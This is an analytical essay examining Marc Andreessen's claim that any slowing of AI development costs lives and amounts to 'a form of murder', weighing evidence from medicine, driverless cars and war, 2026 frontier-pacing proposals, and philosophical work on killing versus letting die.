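# Marc Andreessen's argument that slowing AI costs lives

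## What Andreessen wrote in 2023 and what he has said since

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, argues that artificial intelligence will save lives and that slowing it down will therefore lead to deaths. He made this argument in an essay in June 2023 and in a manifesto that October, where he called such deaths "a form of murder". Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, introduces him as co-author of Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founder of the browser company Netscape. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz later founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investment firm that backs technology companies, including AI companies.

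Andreessen posted his essay on June 6, 2023, in response to that spring's public warnings about AI. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Andreessen names neither document, but he complains of people "making extremely dramatic public statements about the dangers of AI".

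### The June essay

Andreessen (2023) argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* that smarter people do better on almost everything social scientists measure, including health and length of life, and that human intelligence has raised the standard of living roughly 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. He reasons that AI will extend that intelligence, so it should improve all the same outcomes further. He predicts that every child will have an endlessly patient AI tutor, every scientist will have an AI collaborator, and new medicines will multiply. He lists "curing all diseases" among the challenges that AI will let people take on. He also expects AI to cut wartime death rates "dramatically", because commanders and political leaders with AI advisers will make fewer terrible decisions under pressure.

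Andreessen gives no figures or dates for the medical and military forecasts. The critic Alan Jacobs points out in his notes on Andreessen that the war forecast also assumes mass killing in war comes from poor information. Jacobs objects that nations at war often mean to kill a great many people, and that an AI adviser would help them do it.

Andreessen concludes from these benefits that developing and spreading AI is "a moral obligation" to ourselves, our children and our future. Most of the rest of the essay addresses five fears, four of which he rejects. He thinks the idea that AI will kill everyone is a "category error", because AI is code that people own and control. Others fear that AI will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation, but he considers censorship the greater danger. His precedent is the "trust and safety" teams that write and enforce rules on content and conduct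 for online platforms. Once any framework for restricting speech exists, he argues, pressure groups and governments will keep widening it. He thinks the fear of mass unemployment wrongly assumes that there is a fixed amount of work to do. On inequality, he argues that whoever owns a technology earns most by selling it to everybody.

He accepts the fifth fear, misuse. He says there is "no question" that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile states do harm, and he proposes enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defense.

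In a section near the end titled "The Actual Risk Of Not Pursuing AI With Maximum Force And Speed", Andreessen writes that the single greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not. The section is not about deaths from delay, meaning deaths that occur because a life-saving technology arrives later than it would have, although anyone who knows the manifesto would expect it to be. His closing plan would let large companies and startups build "as fast and aggressively as they can", with no government protection from competitors, and would leave open-source AI free of regulatory barriers. Governments would work with the private sector to use AI against threats, in which he includes malnutrition and disease, and to secure Western dominance.

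### The manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on October 16, Andreessen (2023) widened the subject to technology in general, along with markets, energy and growth. He discusses AI in only part of one section, "Intelligence", and the sentence about murder comes near the end of it. Before that sentence, he writes that AI "can save lives – if we let it". He says medicine is still in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve by working on cures together, and that AI can fix scores of common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

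"We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he then writes. "Deaths that were preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing," he continues, "is a form of murder." (The singular verb is his.)

Andreessen uses "deceleration" for anything that makes AI advance more slowly, from regulation to a full pause. Because he wrote "any deceleration," the claim covers a safety test that delays a model by a month as well as an outright ban. Journalists interpreted the claim differently. 404 Media took it to be about regulation. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) read it as covering any pause in AI development that limits preventable deaths. Fortune (2023) asked whether anybody was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI might end.

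Fortune's first question points to a real gap in Andreessen's argument. The March letter called for a pause on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models and the training runs that produce them. That category doesn't include software that brakes a car before a collision, or many of the systems that chemists use to look for drugs. Andreessen doesn't make this distinction because he writes about "AI" as one thing that either advances or is held back.

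In the second sentence, Andreessen calls deaths "murder" without naming a murderer. He also describes AI as "prevented from existing", although a pause only postpones it. The distinction makes no difference to a patient who dies in the meantime, but it greatly affects the number of deaths, because a postponed cure still saves everyone who falls ill after it arrives.

The list of enemies comes near the end. "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas," Andreessen writes. He says a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life has gone on for six decades under twelve names. The first is "existential risk", the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The others are, in order, "sustainability", "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for companies), the United Nations' "Sustainable Development Goals", "social responsibility", "stakeholder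 capitalism", the "Precautionary Principle" (which asks for caution where the harm from something new is uncertain), "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management", and two names from the environmental movement, "de-growth" and "the limits of growth".

Andreessen treats the field that studies extinction risk, the staff who moderate online platforms, and corporate sustainability reports as parts of one campaign. The only evidence he offers that the twelve ideas have a common origin is his remark that many of them derive from Communism.

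Andreessen's second list of enemies includes institutions and people as well as ideas. He names stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, cartels, decaying institutions and the experts of the "ivory tower". He also includes deceleration, de-growth and depopulation, which he describes as a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and for "more suffering and death". He says people who hold these views are "captured" and suffer from resentment, and that techno-optimists should help them out of it. This is gentler than accusing them of murder, and hard to reconcile with that accusation, which would hold someone responsible for the deaths.

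Even the fairly sympathetic *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) treated the list as a mistake. It called Andreessen an iconic technologist whose views on the future matter, but said he "jumps the shark" near the end. 404 Media more bluntly accused him of "fighting a strawman", since most reasonable people like technology in the abstract. Axios noted that he nonetheless had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was about to appear as a star guest at Schumer's forum on AI on October 24.

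### From argument to creed

In his June essay, Andreessen called his opponents hysterical, paid to be pessimistic, and members of a cult, but he also answered their fears one at a time, with reasons, and conceded some points. He acknowledged that many new technologies "have led to bad outcomes" and that the existence of a panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about. He did not call delay murder in that essay. The closest he came was describing a "moral obligation" to develop AI, which is a weaker claim because a person can fail in an obligation without killing anyone.

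Andreessen's moral charge became much graver between June and October, while the support he gave for it shrank. He wrote the October manifesto as a creed, with line after line opening with "We believe". Instead of notes and citations, he lists "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" and tells readers to study their work. He leaves out the misuse of AI, the one danger he had accepted in June. He also doesn't name China, which had been central to the greatest risk he described, and includes only a general line about "autocratic rivals".

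Andreessen's list of patron saints begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, the pseudonymous accounts behind effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology and AI to advance as fast as possible. Its name is a play on effective altruism, the charitable movement where much of the early concern about AI risk began. Andreessen never uses the full phrase "effective accelerationism" in the manifesto, but he declares belief in "accelerationism", which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development. He also takes the phrase "techno-capital machine", meaning technology and markets working together, from Nick Land, a philosopher whom accelerationists often cite. Gizmodo placed the manifesto in a broader movement that wants to remove every guardrail from technological development. That seems a fair description of the manifesto's spirit, though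 in June Andreessen wanted the police to pursue people who commit crimes with AI.

### The argument as five premises

Neither text contains the whole argument in order. Put together, they yield this:

1. AI will prevent many deaths.
2. Slowing AI delays this.
3. So slowing AI costs lives.
4. Causing such deaths is a form of murder.
5. No danger from AI is large enough to outweigh them.

Together these lead to the conclusion that nobody should slow AI down. Strictly speaking, the third line is an inference from the first two, but Andreessen asserts it outright, so it can count as a premise.

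He supports them very unevenly. For the first, he offers the promises in both texts, but he usually writes that AI *can* save lives or that causes of death *can* be fixed, and the argument requires "will". His only support for the second is the phrase "if we let it", and a remark he made in June weakens that premise. While discussing inequality, he wrote that health care is among the sectors most resistant to new technology and most subject to government intervention. If so, the speed of AI research is only one of the factors that determine when a patient gets a treatment, and perhaps a minor one.

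The third claim has a separate problem because it covers "any" slowdown. Taken literally, it would be refuted by a single slowdown that killed nobody, and a two-week delay to an image generator would probably be enough. A more charitable reading is that slowing frontier AI costs lives on balance. This is harder to refute and more worth testing, but testing it requires the kind of estimates that Andreessen does not provide in either text.

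He states the fourth premise once, in the sentence about murder, and gives no argument for it. He never states the fifth in the manifesto, where "existential risk" appears only in the list of enemies. He defends it in the June essay, where he dismisses the risk of extinction. Yet the conclusion depends on the fifth premise. If a delay caused a million deaths but also removed a small chance that everybody dies, someone could accept the first four premises and still choose the delay.

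### Money, politics and the calls for a slowdown

Andreessen has a financial interest in whether AI development slows, and he has not hidden it. He ended the June essay by describing the engineers who build AI as heroes and promising that he and his firm would back as many of them as they could. He also sits on the board of Meta, which develops AI models. These interests are a reason to check his premises carefully, but they do not affect whether the premises are true.

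After the manifesto, a16z entered politics openly, and Horowitz announced that the firm would spend heavily. A hostile commentary in Tech Policy Press described the plan as an attempt to regain influence from legislators who had begun to scrutinize the companies a16z invests in. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to startups and said American technological supremacy was as important as any other political issue. The same month, both men announced their support for Donald Trump. They said they would support any candidate who backed their agenda for small technology companies, but Masnick and Bode's site Techdirt found this explanation unconvincing, given Andreessen's seat at Meta. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a network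 of political action committees that opposes strict AI regulation and started with more than $100 million.

In 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz argued on behalf of startups and American power, which is closer to the June essay than to the manifesto. However, on January 1, 2026, a16z reposted the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) answer listeners' questions about the manifesto. The repost is evidence that the firm still stands behind the text, but the episode was recorded in October 2023, so we can learn little from it about how Andreessen's own thinking has changed.

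Meanwhile, the people calling for deceleration have changed. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the AI industry to slow frontier model development. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists his three steps: AI companies should take in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments should try to bring authoritarian ones into the effort.

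Amodei is hard to class as an enemy of the manifesto. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a bolder forecast than any Andreessen dated. He has also seen the harm delay can do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects to be accused of seeking "regulatory capture", the motive Andreessen suspected in 2023 when AI executives favored regulation. Amodei accepts the first premise almost entirely and has some sympathy for the second. He rejects the fifth because he thinks the dangers, including loss of control over AI systems and their use in bioterrorism, are now growing faster than the means of preventing them.

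## Would slowing AI cost lives, and how many?

Andreessen says that any slowdown costs lives, but he never says how many. A rough estimate needs three quantities. Let B be the number of deaths a year that AI would eventually prevent, and d the length of the slowdown in years. Let f be the pass-through, meaning the share of a delay in frontier AI that turns into a delay in treatments and tools that save lives. Deaths from delay then come to about

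B × d × f

The United Nations estimates that a little over 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent about a tenth of those deaths, or 6 million a year. A one-year slowdown would then lead to 6 million more deaths if it delayed the benefits to patients by a full year (f = 1), and 1.5 million if it delayed them by three months (f = 0.25). The tenth is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured the actual share.

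The formula works even if cures arrive gradually. If the number of deaths that AI prevents each year climbs slowly from zero to B and then levels off, a delay shifts the whole curve later by d × f years. The area between the two curves, which is the number of extra deaths, is still B × d × f. This loss happens only once, because the treatment does eventually arrive. The extra deaths come around the date when the treatment would have arrived, not during the slowdown. If a pause in 2026 moves a cure from 2036 to 2037, the people who die because of the pause are patients in 2036, and anything that speeds up the work before then could still save them.

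Preventing a death means postponing it, so life-years are a useful second measure. A 30-year-old who survives a car crash may live another 50 years, while an 85-year-old who survives cancer may live only a few more. Saving 6 million lives adds 30 million life-years if the average gain is five years, and 240 million if it is 40. A delay to safer cars therefore loses more life-years per death than a delay to most cancer drugs.

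### Medicine, cars and war

Some of the best evidence on AI in medicine comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports on a randomized trial of about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that most needed only one radiologist. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

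The trial did not measure deaths. Catching more cancers early should save some lives, but screening also finds cancers that would never have killed anyone, so these percentages can't be converted into a number of deaths prevented. The trial is also weak evidence against slowing frontier AI. The women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the AI was a specialized image reader, which the pause requested in the 2023 letter would not have covered.

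Drug discovery is at an earlier stage. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest round of testing before a company applies for approval. Insilico says this is the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. If so, no drug of this kind has reached the market yet. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Demsas (2026) writes in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that better screening "is not what everyone means" when they talk about curing cancer, and the Swedish result does fall far short of Andreessen's "curing all diseases."

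Car crashes are probably Andreessen's best example. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo employees wrote the paper, although it passed peer review. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the taxis' 56.7 million miles are too few to compare deaths directly.

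The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people die on the roads each year. If driverless cars cut deaths everywhere by 85%, they would save about a million people a year, most of them in poorer countries where Waymo does not operate. Price, permits and road conditions probably limit the spread of driverless cars to those countries more than the pace of frontier AI development does.

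The record on war is worse for Andreessen's argument. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026), and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

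If the only problem was outdated intelligence, better AI might have caught the mistake, but if officers trusted the system too much, AI contributed to the deaths. Andreessen predicted that commanders with AI would make fewer terrible decisions, but a system that lets them attack a thousand targets in a day can kill more people even if each decision is slightly better. One strike can't show whether AI raises or lowers deaths in war overall, but it does show that B has to be a net figure, the deaths AI prevents minus the deaths it causes.

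### Does a delay in frontier AI reach patients?

Andreessen's claim that AI can save lives therefore looks sound for some specialized tools, but there is less evidence that slowing *frontier* AI would delay such benefits.

Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Amodei once mentored, made the case for low pass-through in June 2026, in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and had had her ovaries removed a few weeks earlier. Even so, she is "rooting for delays" in superhuman AI, partly because she doubts it would cure cancer soon.

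Pierson argues that AI is strongest where it can generate endless data and experiment freely, as in chess and, to a large extent, mathematics and coding. Cancer data are finite and come from biological experiments and clinical trials, which cannot run at the speed of a computer, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. She also thinks medicine underuses the AI it already has. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, won its makers a Nobel Prize but has not yet revolutionized drug development.

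She concedes that general-purpose AI helps. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyze medical data, and now they describe what they want in plain English and let AI do the rest. Her own lab is therefore evidence that at least some progress in frontier models carries over to medical research.

Andreessen replied, "Did cancer write this?" The joke implies that Pierson sides with the disease and doesn't address her points about trials and data.

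Amodei gives a much better answer in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners, working as millions of copies, could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer mortality by 95%. Shimabukuro (2026) points out that this forecast already allows for animal experiments and clinical trials that software cannot speed up. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so a 95% cut would put B above 9 million for cancer alone. The forecast he made in September 2026 covers most major diseases, so it implies a larger number.

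A post on the costs of caution on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence made a similar argument. It said that anyone who thought humanity might cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure much sooner once AI can do the researchers' work. One commenter replied that curing cancer does not require artificial general intelligence, and that there is a middle ground between going "all in" and stopping.

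A few months' delay in AI can matter even though drug trials take years, because the trials don't shorten the delay. Suppose a drug needs six years of testing, whoever discovers it. If a slowdown delays the discovery by a year, approval also comes a year later, and pass-through is 1.

A delay to AI causes a shorter delay in medicine only where something else is already holding up the work. If promising drugs are already waiting for money, laboratory space or trial patients, a drug discovered a year late may reach patients only slightly later than it otherwise would have. The main question between Pierson and Amodei is therefore whether medicine lacks good candidates or the means to test them.

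Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. She thinks medical research is short of resources, and said on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology that there are already more scientists than laboratories can equip. By some estimates, the time medical knowledge takes to double has fallen from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days, yet the number of treatments that regulators approve has stayed roughly flat.

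This is suggestive, but more knowledge doesn't necessarily produce more good drug candidates. Amodei can reply that the flat approval figures show how rarely human researchers find a drug that works well. In his 2024 essay he also argued that trials are slow partly because most new drugs have small or ambiguous effects, which take many patients and a long time to detect. If AI found drugs with large effects, their trials would be shorter.

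Javorsky's other point is harder to answer. She says the medical progress people credit to AI comes mostly from scientists who build specialized models on curated data. Her examples are software for predicting whether a compound will be toxic, designing new molecules, and helping surgeons tell whether they have removed a whole tumor. She says small startups and universities build these tools, while the promise of superintelligence "surfs" on their success.

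If she is right, it matters a great deal what a government slows, though Andreessen's claim covers "any deceleration." A rule that kept a proven screening tool out of hospitals for a year would delay its benefit by a year, so pass-through would be close to 1. A limit on training the largest general models would not delay that tool.

Javorsky goes further and suggests that the race for superintelligence takes money away from medicine. She compares more than $540 billion of spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute, and says venture funding for biotech is at a ten-year low. The comparison is lopsided because it sets an entire industry against one public agency that funds research on one disease. Investors who stopped paying for data centers also might not fund cancer laboratories instead.

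The pass-through from frontier AI to medicine (f) is probably well below 1 now, and will probably rise as general models do more of the research. If so, a slowdown now would cause few deaths, but a later one would cause more. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured f.

### What the slowdown proposals would delay

The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, though not on AI development in general, and asked researchers to make existing systems safer and more accurate in the meantime. The laboratories did not pause. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

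The proposals of 2026 are milder in some respects. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Dean Ball, who signed it, said in a post quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Patients could then get new treatments sooner than at today's pace but later than without the slowdown. Deaths from delay depend only on the comparison with no slowdown.

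Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He didn't specify how long the slowdown should last, but said that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

Amodei became more specific on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law for frontier companies. The law would impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen this period. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists the other parts, which include capability thresholds that a company could not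 pass without matching gains in safety, and government power to block training. These have no fixed length and could cause a far longer delay than the waiting period if safety research stalled.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait on its own, during which safety and security staff may use a new model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company also delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. The release pause could affect medical researchers most directly, since it keeps them from using a finished model.

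Entering these lengths into the formula, with B still at 6 million, gives the following:

| Proposal | Length | Deaths if f = 1 | Deaths if f = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait, for one model | 14 days | 230,000 | 58,000 |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | 6 weeks | 690,000 | 170,000 |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait, for one model | 60–90 days | 1.0–1.5 million | 250,000–370,000 |
| The 2023 pause letter | 6 months | 3 million | 750,000 |
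| The extra time Amodei hopes for | 1–2 years | 6–12 million | 1.5–3 million |

These figures are too high for most of the proposals, even if B is right, because they assume that each measure delays the whole frontier by its full length. During Anthropic's 14 days, its researchers can keep using the previous model to work on the next one, and other companies do not stop. The true d might be a few days or zero.

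Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects from the opposite side that the wait is far too short to matter. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. He wants the company to stop unconditionally, so there is no value of d to enter in the table for his proposal.

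Still, the table supports Andreessen's argument more than his critics usually acknowledge. If AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, a one-year delay at the frontier would lead to 60,000 more deaths even at a pass-through of 1%. People who want a slowdown can't assume that it would cause no deaths, but they can dispute the 6 million figure or argue that a benefit of the delay, such as a lower risk of extinction, outweighs those deaths.

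### Could a slower frontier speed up adoption?

Pass-through could even be negative, in which case slowing the frontier would bring some benefits sooner. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, suggests that pacing would help the leading laboratories strategically by giving them time to reduce the overhangs caused by advances in their models. An overhang usually means capability that has built up faster than anyone has put it to use.

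Releasing new models less often might help hospitals adopt AI. A hospital needs months to test an AI tool, train its staff and satisfy its regulators. If a much better model appears before it finishes, the hospital may start again or wait for the next one. With fewer new models, more hospitals would finish, and engineers and safety staff at AI companies could spend more time making existing models reliable enough for doctors to use.

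Pierson's essay gives the example of Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic feared that people would use the model to develop biological weapons, so it temporarily blocked answers to most basic biology questions. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. If Anthropic had taken longer to build precise safeguards before the release, cancer researchers might have had a useful model sooner.

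But newer models are often cheaper and easier to use, which speeds up adoption. A hospital that already has a good image reader and hasn't installed it may lack money or staff, and slowing frontier development would provide neither. The Fable 5 case supports delaying a particular release until its safeguards work, which is roughly what Anthropic is now doing. It supports slowing the training of every frontier model by a year much less strongly.

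## Are deaths from delay a form of murder, and is growth a duty?

Suppose a slowdown does cause a large number of deaths. Andreessen still has to show that causing them is "a form of murder."

In most legal systems, murder is an unlawful killing by someone who intends it, or whose state of mind the law treats as equally bad. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have borrowed from, includes killers who were practically certain that someone would die. A legislator who foresees deaths from delay therefore can't clear herself just by saying she didn't want them. Her better defense is that passing a law is lawful, and that the patients die of a disease she did not give them.

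Since Andreessen writes "a form of" murder, he is presumably making a moral claim. His claim requires slowing AI to be morally close to killing, and philosophers disagree about what counts as close.

### Killing, letting die and preventing a rescue

In *Killing and Letting Die*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot distinguishes starting a sequence of events that ends in a death, such as by poisoning a drink, from letting one continue, such as by failing to save a stranger from an illness. She argues that a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide may leave behind a sixth person who needs rescuing from something else, but may not run over a sixth person who is trapped on the road, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. Her explanation is that interfering with someone usually requires more justification than withholding help. She adds that we don't consider buying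 a winter coat instead of donating the money equivalent to murder.

James Rachels denied that killing is in itself worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts his best-known example. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels suggests that our intuition that killing is worse might reflect only prejudice, selfishness or upbringing. Philippa Foot replies that Jones had a special duty to care for a child, so his failure can be as bad as a killing even if not every failure to help is.

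If Rachels is right, Andreessen gains some support, but he also has to accept that anyone who spends money on comforts when it could have saved a life is in much the same position as a regulator who delays a cure.

Andreessen writes of AI that was "prevented from existing," which makes it like a rescuer whom somebody stopped. Preventing a rescue is neither a standard killing nor a standard case of letting die. McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* examines the related case of removing protection. In one example, a firefighter puts a net under a person who has jumped from a burning building, and the person's enemy kills them by pulling it away. In another, a man who learns that his accountant is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save people in a poor village only lets those people die when he phones to stop the gift.

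On McMahan's account, withdrawing protection counts as letting die only if you provided it yourself and it either needs more effort from you or has not yet started to work. Oddly for Andreessen, this means that a company that holds back its own unreleased model at most lets people die, because the model is its own and isn't yet treating anyone. A government that stops a company from releasing a model looks more like the enemy who removes the net.

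The comparison is imperfect because the net, unlike the AI, was already in place. Other philosophers are more lenient than McMahan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Matthew Hanser thinks preventing a rescue is normally no worse than letting die, but worse when the resources belong to someone else. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place removing a barrier somewhere between doing harm and allowing it. On most of these views, Andreessen has a stronger case against governments than against laboratories that choose to wait.

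### Four people at the beach

A bystander who could swim out to a drowning person stays on the beach and lets them die. He may be a coward, but few people would call him a murderer, and in much of the English-speaking world he has broken no law.

Suppose a man grabs the lifeguard and holds her back for no reason until the swimmer drowns. Most people would say he killed the swimmer, and if he knew what would happen, a prosecutor might well charge him with murder. Andreessen's claim holds only if slowing AI is like holding back the lifeguard.

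But suppose the lifeguard is about to drive a motorboat through a crowd of other swimmers, and the man holds her back because he thinks she will hit them. He does the same thing and foresees the same death, but he now has a possible justification. Whether it is good enough depends on how likely a collision is, how many people are in the way, and whether she could take a slower route. If he keeps holding her after the water has cleared, he loses the justification.

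A regulator who delays a drug until researchers have tested it has a further defense, because she does not yet know whether the drug would save lives and needs the tests to find out. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, many because they don't work or aren't safe.

A slowdown of frontier AI is closest to the motorboat case, and it shares some of the regulator's uncertainty. Its supporters don't intend anyone to die, which helps them but isn't enough to excuse them, since a driver who speeds through a crowd because he is late for work doesn't intend it either. Some supporters, including Amodei, also expect AI to cure diseases, so they can't claim that the possibility of deaths from delay never occurred to them.

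That nobody can name the victims is a weak objection to calling these deaths murder. A man who leaves a bomb in a railway station murders the people it kills, even if he has no idea who they will be. But he can be nearly certain that the bomb will kill somebody, while a legislator who votes for a six-month pause may not delay a single treatment.

So the fourth premise depends on the fifth. Andreessen thinks the boat is safe, so he sees a man holding back a lifeguard for no reason. Someone who thinks the boat may kill the other swimmers sees a hard choice. Even if Andreessen is right about the boat, a man who held the lifeguard back because he reasonably believed it was dangerous made a terrible mistake but did not commit murder.

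American judges have considered a similar argument about medicine. The Abigail Alliance, a patients' group, wanted terminally ill people to have access to drugs that had passed only Phase I, the first stage of human testing. It argued, among other things, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was at odds with the common law on "intentional interference with rescue". A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected this argument in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). The judges stressed that the law withheld the drugs because nobody had yet proved them safe, according to the FDA Law Blog (2007). Interference with rescue is a civil wrong, for which a court may award damages, so the group was alleging something much less serious than murder.

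### The invisible graveyard

Andreessen could make a stronger argument from drug regulation than by calling deaths from delay "murder". Tabarrok (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, points out that when the FDA approves a harmful drug, newspapers can find the victims and write about them. When it fails to approve a good one, people also die, but "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". The agency therefore has a reason to be too cautious even if everyone who works there wants to save lives.

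The economist Sam Peltzman found some evidence for this in 1973. He studied a 1962 law that made companies prove a drug worked before they could sell it. The number of new drugs fell by more than half afterwards, and he saw little sign that the law had mainly kept out useless drugs. New drugs also became rarer in other countries, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

Tabarrok also relies on research by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, who weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They concluded that the FDA was far too conservative about severe diseases. For pancreatic cancer, they would accept about a one-in-four chance that a useless drug is approved, ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which kills a smaller share of patients, they would be stricter than the FDA. Their research supports Andreessen's complaint about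 excessive caution but not his claim about "any" deceleration, because the right amount of caution depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

The physician Bess Stillman described one of these deaths in testimony to New Hampshire legislators. Her husband, Jake, had cancer, and they wanted a stool transplant from a doner who had responded to the cancer drug Keytruda, hoping it would help him respond too. The approvals could have taken longer than he had to live. Their doctor feared professional consequences if the transplant caused a complication, so he would use only stool meant for treating intestinal infections. "Somehow, it was less risky to let Jake die," Stillman said.

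Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, also finds this argument persuasive. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), his response to the manifesto, he writes that medical ethics too often treats 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from delay as a statistic.

Defenders of the FDA reply that a new treatment isn't necessarily a better one. The Petrie-Flom Center (2021), a health law center at Harvard, published a commentary arguing that people who want the best treatments as quickly as possible need high standards. Experts quoted by RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation, note that American patients can already try some unproven drugs under the federal Right to Try Act. Companies may not sell those drugs for profit before showing they work. That rule helps preserve companies' reason to run trials, and without trials nobody could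 tell which delayed drugs would have saved lives.

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan makes a stronger moral argument against these rules. In *Respect Patients’ Choices to Self-Medicate* (Cato Unbound, 2017), she writes that an informed adult can consent to the risks of an untested drug, while "no one consents to the dangers of drug regulation". She therefore considers deaths from regulation morally worse than deaths from risky drugs.

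Her argument is much weaker for AI. A dying patient who takes an untested drug mostly risks their own life, but a company that trains a dangerous model risks the lives of people who never agreed to it. Some drugs have also harmed people who never agreed to the risk. Thalidomide, whose harms helped lead to modern drug testing, did its worst damage to babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy.

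### What about deaths from haste?

If foreseeable deaths from delay are a form of murder, then foreseeable deaths from haste should be too. Suppose a company can release driverless cars now or spend another year making them safer. By Andreessen's standard, it commits a form of murder either way. If it waits, human drivers will kill people whom the cars would have spared. If it releases the cars now, they will kill fewer people than human drivers would have, but some of those people would otherwise have lived.

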